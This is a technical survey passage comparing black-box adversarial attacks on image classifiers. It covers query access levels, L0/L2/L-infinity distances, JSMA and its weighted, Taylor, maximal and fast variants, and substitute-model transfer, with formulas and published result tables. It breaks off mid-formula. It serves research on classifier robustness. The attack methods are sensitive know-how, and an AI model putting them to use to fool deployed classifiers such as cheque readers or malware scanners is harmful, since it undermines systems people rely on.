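# Adversarial attacks that use only a classifier's outputs: GenAttack, the Pointwise attack and the JSMA family compared

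## What an attacker who sees only outputs knows, and how attacks are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier misclassifies it. For example, a person still sees a cat in an altered photograph, but the classifier labels it "dog". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to build such inputs for linear models and neural networks. Both groups needed access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

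Outsiders rarely have a model's weights. With a bank's cheque reader or a cloud image service, an attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. Researchers call this the black-box setting and have built many attacks for it. GenAttack evolves a population of altered images, keeping those whose class scores move towards the attacker's goal. The Pointwise attack adds noise until the classifier errs, then undoes every change that isn't needed to maintain the error. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses the model's derivatives to pick which features to change. The original JSMA needs the weights to compute these derivatives, so only versions that get them, or a replacement for them, some other way work in the black-box setting.

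### The attack as a search problem

A classifier with $m$ classes is a function $F$. It takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers called features (such as the pixels of an image), and returns $m$ scores $F(x)_1, \dots, F(x)_m$. These are usually probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, $\arg\max_i F(x)_i$.

Suppose the classifier gives $x$ its correct label $y$. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. It looks for a nearby input $x'$ on which the score of the true class is as low as possible:

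$$\min_{x'} F(x')_y \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

$D$ is some measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the most change the attacker allows. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class $t$, so it pushes that score up instead:

$$\max_{x'} F(x')_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, set up both problems this way for black-and-white images and measure distance by the number of changed pixels.

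Many attacks minimise the margin, $F(x')_y - \max_{i \ne y} F(x')_i$, which is negative exactly when another class scores higher than the true class. Lowering the true class's score may not be enough to change the label. If that score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while two other classes have 0.3 each, the label stays the same. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) adds the limit that matters most to an attacker who sees only outputs, a budget of $n$ queries. Each query sends one input to the target classifier and reads its output. The attack starts from a correctly classified input, proposes changes, and fails if the budget runs out while the margin is still positive.

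All of this assumes that the small change does not alter the image's true class. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, that this assumption is implicit in the literature. It is safe for faint noise on a photograph but less safe for a handwritten digit, where changing a few well-placed pixels can turn a 1 into a 7.

### What one query gives away

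An attacker with the weights can compute derivatives, which tell how much each score would rise or fall for a tiny change in each feature. That is a white-box attack. Take away the weights but leave all the class scores, and the attack becomes score-based. The attacker can still estimate the derivatives by measurement. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) gives a common estimator: query $x$, query a copy nudged in a random direction $u$, and compute

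$$g = \frac{J(F(x + \mu u)) - J(F(x))}{\mu}\, u$$

Here $J$ is the quantity the attacker wants to change, such as the margin, and $\mu$ is the size of the nudge. One pair of queries measures the slope along only one direction. Attacks average many such estimates, and each new direction requires at least one more query.

Full probabilities reveal almost as much as the logits, the class values that a network computes before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. With logits $Z(x)_i$, softmax gives

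$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The softmax denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels in a difference of logarithms: $\log F(x)_i - \log F(x)_j = Z(x)_i - Z(x)_j$. Scores of 0.6 and 0.3 therefore imply a logit gap of $\log 2$, about 0.69. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses this identity to rewrite the loss of a white-box attack so that it needs only output probabilities. Rounding undermines this approach. If a service reports 1.00 for the top class and 0.00 for the rest, a small change to the input may not change the reported scores.

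Some services return scores for only the top few classes. Google Cloud Vision did this when Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked it in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, and its scores did not add up to one. This makes a targeted attack harder, because the target class is usually missing from the list and the attacker has no score to increase. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from an image that already belonged to the target class and moved it in stages towards the original image, keeping the target class on the list at every stage.

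In a label-only attack, also called "decision-based" or "hard-label", the attacker sees the predicted class but no scores. Photo apps that tag pictures without a confidence value give this kind of access. Ilyas and colleagues estimated a substitute for the missing score by adding random noise to the current image many times and checking how often the classifier still returned the target label. If the label stays the same under most of the noise, the image is probably far from the boundary with neighbouring classes. Each estimate requires a whole batch of queries.

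All three attacks ran on the same image network, with a randomly chosen target class for each image and the same limit on the size of the change.

| What a query returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Reducing the output from all scores to one multiplied the queries by about four, and leaving only the label multiplied them by roughly another fifty. Some of that increase comes from the algorithms, which differ in each row, and the label-only row is based on 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the others. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image service that charged 2.40 dollars per 1,000 queries after a free allowance. At that rate, the median attack costs about 28 dollars with full scores and about 6,500 dollars with labels alone.

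Since then, the number of queries that label-only attacks need has fallen sharply. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, describe SurFree, which needs 500 queries or fewer, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still reports that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands. Such figures come from attacks with different goals, distance limits and target models, so they may not be comparable.

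In principle, more access can only help, because an attacker who has scores can ignore them. Published attacks do not always get stronger with more access, however. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for top-few scores. They built a better one, but it still did worse than an existing label-only attack, which suggests that researchers have neglected the top-few setting. The usual ranking does hold between full scores and labels, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) treats score-based attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against.

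The remaining route goes around the target. The attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on that, and hopes that the result also fools the target. This can work with no queries to the target at all, for instance when a malware author cannot reach the victim's scanner before the real attempt. With queries, the attacker can use the target's answers as training labels. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) did this with labels only, and remarks that labels encode less about the model than probabilities do. (NIST's taxonomy describes the same line of work as using score-based queries, which does not match the 2016 paper's own threat model.)

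The names for these settings are inconsistent. Ilyas and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who sees every class probability. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reserves the term for an attacker who sees only the label. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) calls access to logits but not weights "gray-box". NIST uses that term for other kinds of partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

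"Semi-black-box" has no settled meaning either. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses it for an attacker with unlimited queries that return a label and a confidence score, which many authors would call black-box. *A Tale of Two Models* (2022) uses "semi-blackbox" for a much stronger attacker, who has a compressed copy of the model, including its weights, taken from a phone or similar device, but not the original on the server. Here the term covers any attack that never sees the target's weights but has more than its labels, such as full scores or a substitute model. "Score-based" and "label-only" are safer terms where the difference matters.

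### Measuring the size of a change

Nearly all the literature uses one or more of three distances. The L0 distance is the number of features that differ. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature.

If an attack changes a four-pixel image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0)$ to $(0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0)$, the differences are 0, 0.3, −0.4 and 0. The L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$, and the L-infinity distance is 0.4.

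The choice of distance determines which changes count as small. Shifting all 784 pixels of a small grey image by 0.05 gives an L-infinity distance of only 0.05, but an L0 distance of 784, the maximum. If a single pixel turns from black to white, L0 is 1, the lowest value for any change, while L-infinity is also 1, its highest value. A small distance on one measure is therefore a poor guide to the other. Most black-box research has used L2 and L-infinity; Mahmood and Rathbun classify the one L0 attack among their 20 as "non-traditional".

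### Why discrete inputs are different

When a pixel can only be black or white, any change to it is a complete flip. For an image with $k$ flipped pixels, L-infinity is always 1 and L2 is always $\sqrt{k}$, so neither norm adds information beyond the count $k$.

This disables the standard methods. Balkanski and colleagues consider two repairs and find problems with both. The attacker could treat the pixels as grey, take small steps and round at the end, but rounding erases the small steps, and the classifier accepts only black-and-white images. Or the attacker could enlarge the steps until pixels flip. Attacks that follow an estimated gradient adjust every pixel at once, so larger steps flip many pixels and visibly alter the image.

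What is left is a choice of which features to change. For exactly $k$ flips among $d$ pixels there are "$d$ choose $k$" candidates:

$$\binom{d}{k} = \frac{d!}{k!\,(d-k)!}$$

For a 28-by-28 image, $d = 784$, and with $k = 7$ this comes to about $3.5 \times 10^{16}$. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 1.1 million years. Candidates with fewer than seven flips add about one per cent. If each feature can take $v$ values instead of two, the count is multiplied by $(v-1)^k$. Words are therefore even harder to search exhaustively, because each has many possible replacements.

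Attacks on discrete inputs therefore take shortcuts. The simplest is a greedy search, which flips each pixel in turn, measures how far the true class's score falls, keeps the flip that lowers it most, and repeats. The measured fall is the discrete counterpart of the derivative that a white-box attacker computes from the weights. Seven rounds over 784 pixels take about 5,500 queries, far fewer than trying every set of seven pixels. However, the search can miss the best set, which may not include the pixel that works best on its own.

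No shortcut is guaranteed to succeed with few flips on every classifier. Balkanski and colleagues prove that there are simple linear classifiers under which every class contains some image that keeps its label through a number of flips proportional to the number of pixels, $d$. For ten classes and 784 pixels, their bound exceeds 150 flips. The guarantee for a random image is far weaker. For a certain two-class classifier it is $\sqrt{d}/8$ flips on average, or 3.5 for 784 pixels. They constructed these classifiers for the proof, and the trained classifiers in their experiments misclassified images after a small number of flips.

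A further difficulty with text and security data is that many altered inputs are useless to the attacker, since a sentence has to keep its meaning and a program has to keep running. NIST cites two studies of network-security classifiers in which attacks carried over from continuous data produced examples that could not exist as real traffic.

### Success rate, queries and test data

Three numbers describe how well an attack does: its success rate, the number of queries it uses, and the distance between the altered input and the original. The success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example within its limits.

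These measures mean little in isolation. Suya and colleagues point out that label-only attacks usually start from an input that already has a wrong label and then shrink its difference from the original input. The success rate of such an attack is therefore informative only under a distance limit. Without a limit, the useful measure is the distance the attack reaches after a given number of queries. Definitions of success also vary. Gong and colleagues count any input whose predicted label changes, whether or not the first prediction was right.

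Queries are also different from iterations, since one iteration may use many queries. Gong and colleagues attacked a speech-command classifier with an evolutionary search that ran for 75 iterations on a population of 10. Each candidate needs its own call to the classifier, so 75 iterations take roughly 750 queries.

Most experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. ImageNet contains a large number of photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes. Measuring the effect of every feature once takes 784 queries on MNIST and 3,072 on CIFAR-10, where each pixel has three colour values. On ImageNet, it takes 268,203 queries at the 299-by-299 input size of the network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked. They estimated that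 earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet, which trained a substitute model or measured one coordinate at a time, needed on the order of millions of queries.

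## JSMA and its variants: choosing which features to change from the model's derivatives

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the effect of every pixel directly, as derivatives, instead of using a query for each one as a greedy search does. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used these derivatives to build JSMA in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. JSMA is a targeted attack that aims for a low L0 distance, so it changes few features but changes each as much as it can.

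JSMA and all the variants in this section compute their derivatives from the weights, so they are all white-box attacks.

### Scoring the features

The Jacobian is a table with one entry for each combination of a feature and a class. The entry $\partial F_j(x)/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output for class $j$ changes as feature $i$ increases. For a 28-by-28 image and ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries. Papernot and colleagues compute it with the chain rule, one layer at a time from the input to the output. The weights stay fixed and only the input varies, whereas training uses similar derivatives to measure how the network's error depends on its weights.

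Papernot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 increases the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative is large in that narrow band and small when either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change will have a large effect.

To push an input towards a target class $t$, JSMA gives each feature a score. The list of scores is the saliency map:

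$$S^+(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t(x)}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \ne t} \dfrac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t(x)}{\partial x_i} \left| \displaystyle\sum_{j \ne t} \dfrac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first zero condition excludes features whose increase would lower the target's score, and the second excludes those whose increase would raise the other classes' combined score. For the remaining features, the product is large when increasing the feature greatly raises the target's score and greatly lowers the combined score of the other classes. A second map, $S^-$, has the same form with both inequalities reversed and finds features to decrease.

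### The search over pairs

Very few pixels meet both conditions on their own. Papernot and colleagues therefore score pairs of pixels, adding up the derivatives of the two before they apply the conditions. For a pair $(p, q)$:

$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial F_t(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

JSMA chooses the pixel pair with the largest $-\alpha_{pq}\,\beta_{pq}$ among all pairs with $\alpha_{pq} > 0$ and $\beta_{pq} < 0$. A pixel that slightly fails one condition on its own can still qualify if its partner makes up the difference.

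Suppose a classifier has three features, all currently at 0, and three classes. It predicts class 1 and the attacker wants class 3. These are made-up derivatives:

| Feature | Class 1 (current) | Class 2 | Class 3 (target) | Classes 1 and 2 together | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −1 | −1 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Feature 1 helps the target most, but it also raises the other two classes slightly, so its score is zero. Feature 2 scores zero because it lowers the target. Only feature 3 qualifies alone. The pairs come out differently:

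- Features 1 and 2: $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = -4$, score 12.
- Features 1 and 3: $\alpha = 6$, $\beta = -1$, score 6.
- Features 2 and 3: $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = -7$, score 7.

JSMA picks features 1 and 2, neither of which qualified alone. It sets both to their maximum value of 1, which is called saturating them, and removes them from the candidates. Then it computes a new Jacobian at the changed input and repeats, never undoing an earlier change. The attack stops when the classifier predicts the target class, when it reaches the limit on changed features, or when no candidates remain.

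Saturation also means that JSMA doesn't need to round pixel values. Image pixels take whole-number values from 0 to 255, so an attack that adds fractions has to round its result. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that most earlier attacks ignored this, but JSMA is an exception because it only sets values to 0 or 255.

### The original result

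Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a version of LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, trained on MNIST. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to turn every image into each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels. It changes two pixels at a time, so this limit allowed 56 steps, or 112 pixels.

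JSMA succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. The successful images differed from the originals in 4.02% of their pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. With failures included, the average was 4.44%. Each image took less than a second to generate.

The attack had difficulty getting digits misclassified as a 1 or a 7, but easily got them misclassified as a 0, 8 or 9. When it decreased pixel values instead of increasing them, it succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels takes away information the network needs to classify an image as any digit.

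An altered digit is a good adversarial example only if people still read it as the original. To test this, the team recruited 349 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered digits, 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed (112 pixels), and 71% of digits with more pixels changed. The limit in the main experiment is therefore about where human accuracy starts to fall sharply.

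### Logits or probabilities

The formulas above use the outputs $F$, but in the experiment Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives of the logits $Z$. They found that softmax produced extreme derivative values, which made the saliency maps less accurate. They later used the softmax probabilities when they tested defensive distillation, which the next section covers. Carlini and Wagner named the two versions JSMA-Z (logits) and JSMA-F (probabilities).

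The choice affects how the attack works. Probabilities add up to 1, so the other classes lose exactly what the target gains:

$$\sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial F_t(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In JSMA-F the two zero conditions are therefore one and the same. A feature's score is the square of its target derivative, and the best pair is always the two features with the highest target derivatives. The argument for pairs, that one feature can make up for another's flaw, only works with logits. (In the worked example, the class derivatives for features 1 and 2 do not add up to zero, so the table can only show logit derivatives.)

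Carlini and Wagner point out a different weakness in JSMA-Z, which treats a change in any logit as equally important. If increasing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA-Z will not increase it. But if that class's probability is near zero, it would probably stay there, and the target's probability would rise.

Carlini and Wagner compared both versions with their own L0 attack on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with no limit on the number of changes. Their attack works in the opposite direction from JSMA, starting with every pixel free to change and then freezing the pixels that contribute least until it can no longer find an adversarial example. All three attacks succeeded every time in the settings below, so the comparison depends on their average L0 distance.

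| Attack | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random target | CIFAR-10, easiest target | CIFAR-10, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 20 | 58 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 25 | 110 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 | 16 | 5.9 | 13 |

JSMA changed at least twice as many features as necessary in every column, and over eight times as many in the worst one. But Carlini and Wagner's attack took two to ten times as long as their optimised version of JSMA.

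It is less clear whether logits or probabilities work better. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, also measured both versions with the easiest target for each image. On MNIST, they found 17.9 changed pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with logits, while Carlini and Wagner found 17 and 20. On CIFAR-10, Wiyatno and Xu found 15.5 with probabilities and 42.2 with logits, while Carlini and Wagner found 25 and 20, so the two teams disagree about which version changes fewer pixels. Both teams took their MNIST architecture from the same earlier paper, so differences in the attack code are a likely cause.

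The names are also inconsistent. Carlini and Wagner use "JSMA-Z" for the logit version in general. Wiyatno and Xu add a plus or minus sign for the direction of the change, so the hyphen in their "JSMA-Z" is a minus sign, and the name refers only to the logit version that decreases pixel values.

### Attacks without a chosen target

The original JSMA requires the attacker to choose a target class and whether to increase or decrease features. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements. Their non-targeted version, NT-JSMA, lowers the score of the true class and succeeds with any wrong label. It applies the existing saliency maps to the true class. $S^-$ then identifies features whose decrease would make that class more likely, so the attack increases them instead.

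Maximal JSMA (M-JSMA) considers more options at each step. It scores every pair of pixels for every class, including the true one, for both increases and decreases in pixel value, then makes the change with the highest score. It records earlier changes so that it doesn't move a pixel back and forth, and it stops as soon as the classifier's label is wrong.

On MNIST, M-JSMA fooled the network on every correctly classified test image and changed 14.9 pixels on average. The original attack's average of 32 is not directly comparable, because Papernot and colleagues averaged over all nine targets, including the difficult ones, while M-JSMA can use whichever wrong class is closest. Ordinary JSMA with the easiest target is a fairer comparison. In tests of both, M-JSMA needed 14.1 pixels on MNIST against 17.9 for JSMA, but it did worse on CIFAR-10, with 19.1 against 15.5. Its practical advantage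 is that the attacker does not have to run nine separate attacks to find the easiest target.

Wiyatno and Xu also tried M-JSMA with smaller steps, changing pixels by 0.1 at a time and by no more than 0.5 in total. The average L2 distance on MNIST fell from 3.04 to 1.71, but the number of changed pixels roughly doubled to 31.5 and the success rate dropped slightly, to 98.2%. Saturating pixels therefore suits an attacker who wants to change few of them, but smaller steps make the change fainter.

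### Weighting the map

*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem that JSMA-Z gives unlikely classes too much influence. For example, an input might have probabilities of 0.5 for class 1, 0.49 for the target, 0.01 for class 3 and 0 for all other classes. Of the non-target classes, only class 1 has much probability to lose, but JSMA-Z gives them all the same weight.

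Their Weighted JSMA (WJSMA) multiplies each non-target derivative by the current probability of that class, replacing $\sum_{k \ne t} \partial Z_k/\partial x_i$ in the map with

$$\sum_{k \ne t} F_k(x)\, \frac{\partial Z_k(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The same sum appears in the derivative of the target's log-probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t(x)}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t(x))\,\frac{\partial Z_t(x)}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \ne t} F_k(x)\, \frac{\partial Z_k(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

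If the target's logit rises and the weighted sum is negative, the target's probability must rise too. Plain JSMA-Z does not guarantee this.

The weights can change which pair the attack picks. In the worked example, suppose the three classes have probabilities 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08. Features 1 and 2 now score 13.4, but features 1 and 3 score 16.0, so the attack picks that pair. This is the better choice because each unit of change to features 1 and 3 raises the target's logit by 9 relative to the current class, compared with 8 for features 1 and 2.

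Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) also accounts for how far each feature can still move. It multiplies each derivative by $\theta_{\max} - x_i$, the distance between the feature's current value and its maximum. If feature 1 in the example were already at 0.9, it could rise by only 0.1, so its large derivative would add little to the score. Features 2 and 3 would then have the highest score. When the attack turns pixels on in black-and-white images, TJSMA makes the same choices as WJSMA, because every available pixel is at 0 and the extra factor is the same for all of them.

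Combey and colleagues tested the targeted versions on correctly classified test images, trying all nine wrong classes for each image and allowing 56 steps on both datasets.

| Attack | MNIST success rate | MNIST average L0 | CIFAR-10 success rate | CIFAR-10 average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| WJSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| TJSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

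The L0 averages cover successful attacks only. The new versions also needed fewer steps, so on 1,000 MNIST images WJSMA ran 1.28 times as fast as JSMA, and TJSMA ran 1.41 times as fast. The baseline uses logits, so JSMA-F, which uses probabilities, may already achieve some of the gain.

JSMA's 87% success rate here is ten points below the original 97%, on the same dataset and with the same limit on changes. Combey and colleagues attribute the difference to their network, a better-trained LeNet with 99.49% accuracy on the test set. When they attacked a second network with 98.94% accuracy, JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time. A difference of about half a percentage point in the networks' accuracy came with a nine-point difference in JSMA's success rate, about as much as the gain from WJSMA.

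They also adapted the weights to the non-targeted attacks and tested these on photographs of traffic signs. Weighted M-JSMA succeeded on 99.37% of images with 15.5 changes on average, compared with 98.44% and 19.0 for M-JSMA. Carlini and Wagner's attack made the fewest changes, 13.6 on average. It took about 72 hours for the 1,000 images, while Weighted M-JSMA took under two hours.

### The cost of pairs on large images

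The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million pairs of colour values, and a 299-by-299 colour photograph has 36 billion. JSMA has to repeat the search at every step.

Carlini and Wagner therefore could not run JSMA on ImageNet and recorded a success rate of 0% for both versions. That figure reflects the computation required, not attacks that ran to the end and failed. They tried choosing single features instead of pairs, but success fell dramatically. JSMA-F could in principle avoid the pair search by sorting the features by target derivative, since the best pair is always the two with the highest values. Malware versions of JSMA avoid pairs and add one feature at a time, as *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) describes.

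For untargeted attacks, *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025) replaces the full Jacobian with two gradients, each containing one derivative per feature. The "suppression" gradient points towards a lower score for the current class, and the "excitation" gradient towards higher scores for all the others. FastJSMA rescales the two, giving more weight to suppression, adds them together and changes the pixels with the highest totals, one per step. It also tries boosting about $\sqrt{N}$ likely wrong classes in turn, where $N$ is the number of classes. By the paper's own analysis, this reduces the computation for $M$ pixels from the order of $M^2 N$ to the order of $M\sqrt{N}$.

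The team compared the attacks on ResNet18, a widely used image network, and let each attack change at most 8 pixels per image. Times are in microseconds per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success rate | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-100 success rate | CIFAR-100 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 | 15.31% | 3 |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 | 43.87% | 61,166 |
| WJSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 | 49.78% | 51,065 |
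| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 45.30% | 751 |

FastJSMA took 2.9% of JSMA's time on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but WJSMA had a higher success rate on both. On ImageNet, FastJSMA fooled the network on 54.89% of images with 196 changed pixels, in about 8 milliseconds each, while JSMA and WJSMA ran out of memory. FastJSMA is better understood as an approximation of JSMA, although Gao and colleagues call it mathematically equivalent, because it drops the zero conditions and adds two gradients where JSMA multiplies two sums.

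Other white-box attacks now achieve smaller L0 distances than this family. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count of changed features with a smooth approximation and minimises it by gradient descent. With no limit on changes, its untargeted attack always succeeded against a standard ImageNet network and changed a median of 5 values.

### Why JSMA is not a black-box attack

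*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) calls JSMA "a black-box attack" that only assumes a network with differentiable activation functions. This is wrong, because computing the derivatives with the chain rule requires the value of every weight between the input and the output. The survey also contradicts this label when it introduces a later attack that estimates gradients from queries, where it describes all the earlier methods, including JSMA, as dependent on gradients and therefore white-box.

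The original paper's wording may have caused the confusion. Papernot and colleagues write that their algorithms need only "knowledge of the DNN architecture" (DNN stands for deep neural network). They define "architecture" to include the weights, although the phrase sounds as if it means only the number and type of layers. They also describe a weaker "oracle" attacker, who can only submit inputs and see the resulting classifications, but they do not claim that JSMA works for that attacker.

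*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) correctly lists JSMA as white-box but wrongly says that the attacker must also know the training data. The attack never uses that data. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the whole Jacobian from the input alone.

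## Running JSMA without the weights: substitute models and measured derivatives

An attacker without the weights can still build a saliency map in two ways. One is to train a substitute model, whose weights the attacker knows, and run JSMA on that. Training the substitute requires only labels from the target. The other is to change the target's input one feature at a time and measure how the scores change.

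### Training a substitute on the target's labels

Papernot and colleagues developed the substitute attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. The attacker collects a small set of inputs, for example ten images of each digit, queries the target for their labels and trains a network on the result. A hundred images reveal little about where the target's class boundaries lie, so the attacker needs more. Random inputs don't help: substitutes that the team trained on Gaussian noise failed to learn. The team instead made new images from the old ones, using the substitute's own Jacobian:

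$$S_{\rho+1} = \{\, x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho \,\} \cup S_\rho$$

$S_\rho$ is the training set after $\rho$ rounds and $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's label for $x$. $J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the part of the substitute's Jacobian for that label, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each derivative. With $\lambda = 0.1$, each new image is an old one with its pixels moved by 0.1 in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the label. The attacker queries the target for labels for the new images, retrains the substitute from scratch and repeats.

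Each round doubles the set, so starting with $n$ images requires $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries over $\rho$ rounds. A hundred images become 800 after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To limit this growth, the attacker can double the set for only the first $\sigma$ rounds and then extend $\kappa$ randomly chosen images per round, which requires $n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$ queries in total. With $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, six rounds take 2,000 queries and ten take 3,600. Once the substitute is ready, the attacker can use it on any number of images without querying the target again.

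The success rates that made this attack well known come from using the fast gradient sign method on the substitute, not JSMA. The team trained digit classifiers on three commercial services, and these misclassified 84.24% (MetaMind), 96.19% (Amazon) and 88.94% (Google) of the adversarial images. The Amazon and Google attacks used 800 queries each. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, here 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its L0 distance can be as high as 784.

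### How well JSMA's changes transfer

The team tested JSMA separately, on nine substitutes for their own digit classifier. They made the attack continue after the substitute gave the wrong label, until it had changed a fixed share of the pixels. On average, the target misclassified 14.70% of the images with 56 pixels (7.14%) changed, and 55.53% with 224 pixels (28.57%) changed. These rates count any wrong label, although JSMA aims for a particular one.

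A change of 224 pixels is also twice the 112-pixel limit in the original JSMA experiment. People in that study correctly read only 71% of digits with more than 112 changed pixels, so many of the images that fooled the target might have confused people too.

Combey and colleagues ran the untargeted versions of JSMA, Weighted JSMA and Taylor JSMA on a substitute for a traffic-sign classifier. They trained the substitute from labels only, with the same augmentation method. The table gives the share of images that the target misclassified when each attack changed exactly 1%, 3% or 5% of the 3,072 colour values (about 31, 92 or 154).

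| Untargeted attack on the substitute | 1% changed | 3% changed | 5% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, logits | 43.0% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| Weighted JSMA, logits | 46.5% | 67.2% | 73.6% |
| Taylor JSMA, logits | 48.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% |
| JSMA, probabilities | 48.1% | 69.3% | 76.3% |
| Weighted JSMA, probabilities | 44.8% | 64.1% | 71.1% |
| Taylor JSMA, probabilities | 50.3% | 70.7% | 77.2% |

Taylor JSMA transferred best in both versions, but its lead over plain JSMA with probabilities was at most about two points. Weighting alone improved transfer with logits and reduced it with probabilities. These differences are all small compared with the drop in performance from not having the weights. In the white-box test on traffic signs, untargeted Taylor JSMA succeeded on 96.87% of images and changed about 16 values on average. Through the substitute, it needed 154 values to reach 77.9%, even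 though it fooled the substitute 99.9% of the time. Combey and colleagues don't report how many queries they used to train the substitute.

Transfer also depends heavily on how similar the two models are. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, used the iterative fast gradient sign method to make adversarial CIFAR-10 images on one network, then tried them on two others. A network of the same family misclassified 99.0% of them, and a simpler network misclassified 33.7%. When the attack had to produce a chosen class, the rates were 71.8% and 5.1%.

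Targeted attacks built on a substitute can transfer poorly even when the substitute has the target's exact architecture. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained such a substitute from 150 images with the augmentation method above and attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The target gave the chosen label to only 26.74% of the MNIST images and 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. Their own attack, which measures derivatives on the target itself, succeeded on 98.9% for MNIST and about 97% for CIFAR-10.

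### One query per feature

On black-and-white images, measuring is simple. Let $x^{(i)}$ be the image with pixel $i$ flipped. The attacker queries it once and computes, for every class $j$,

$$\Delta_{ij} = F_j(x^{(i)}) - F_j(x)$$

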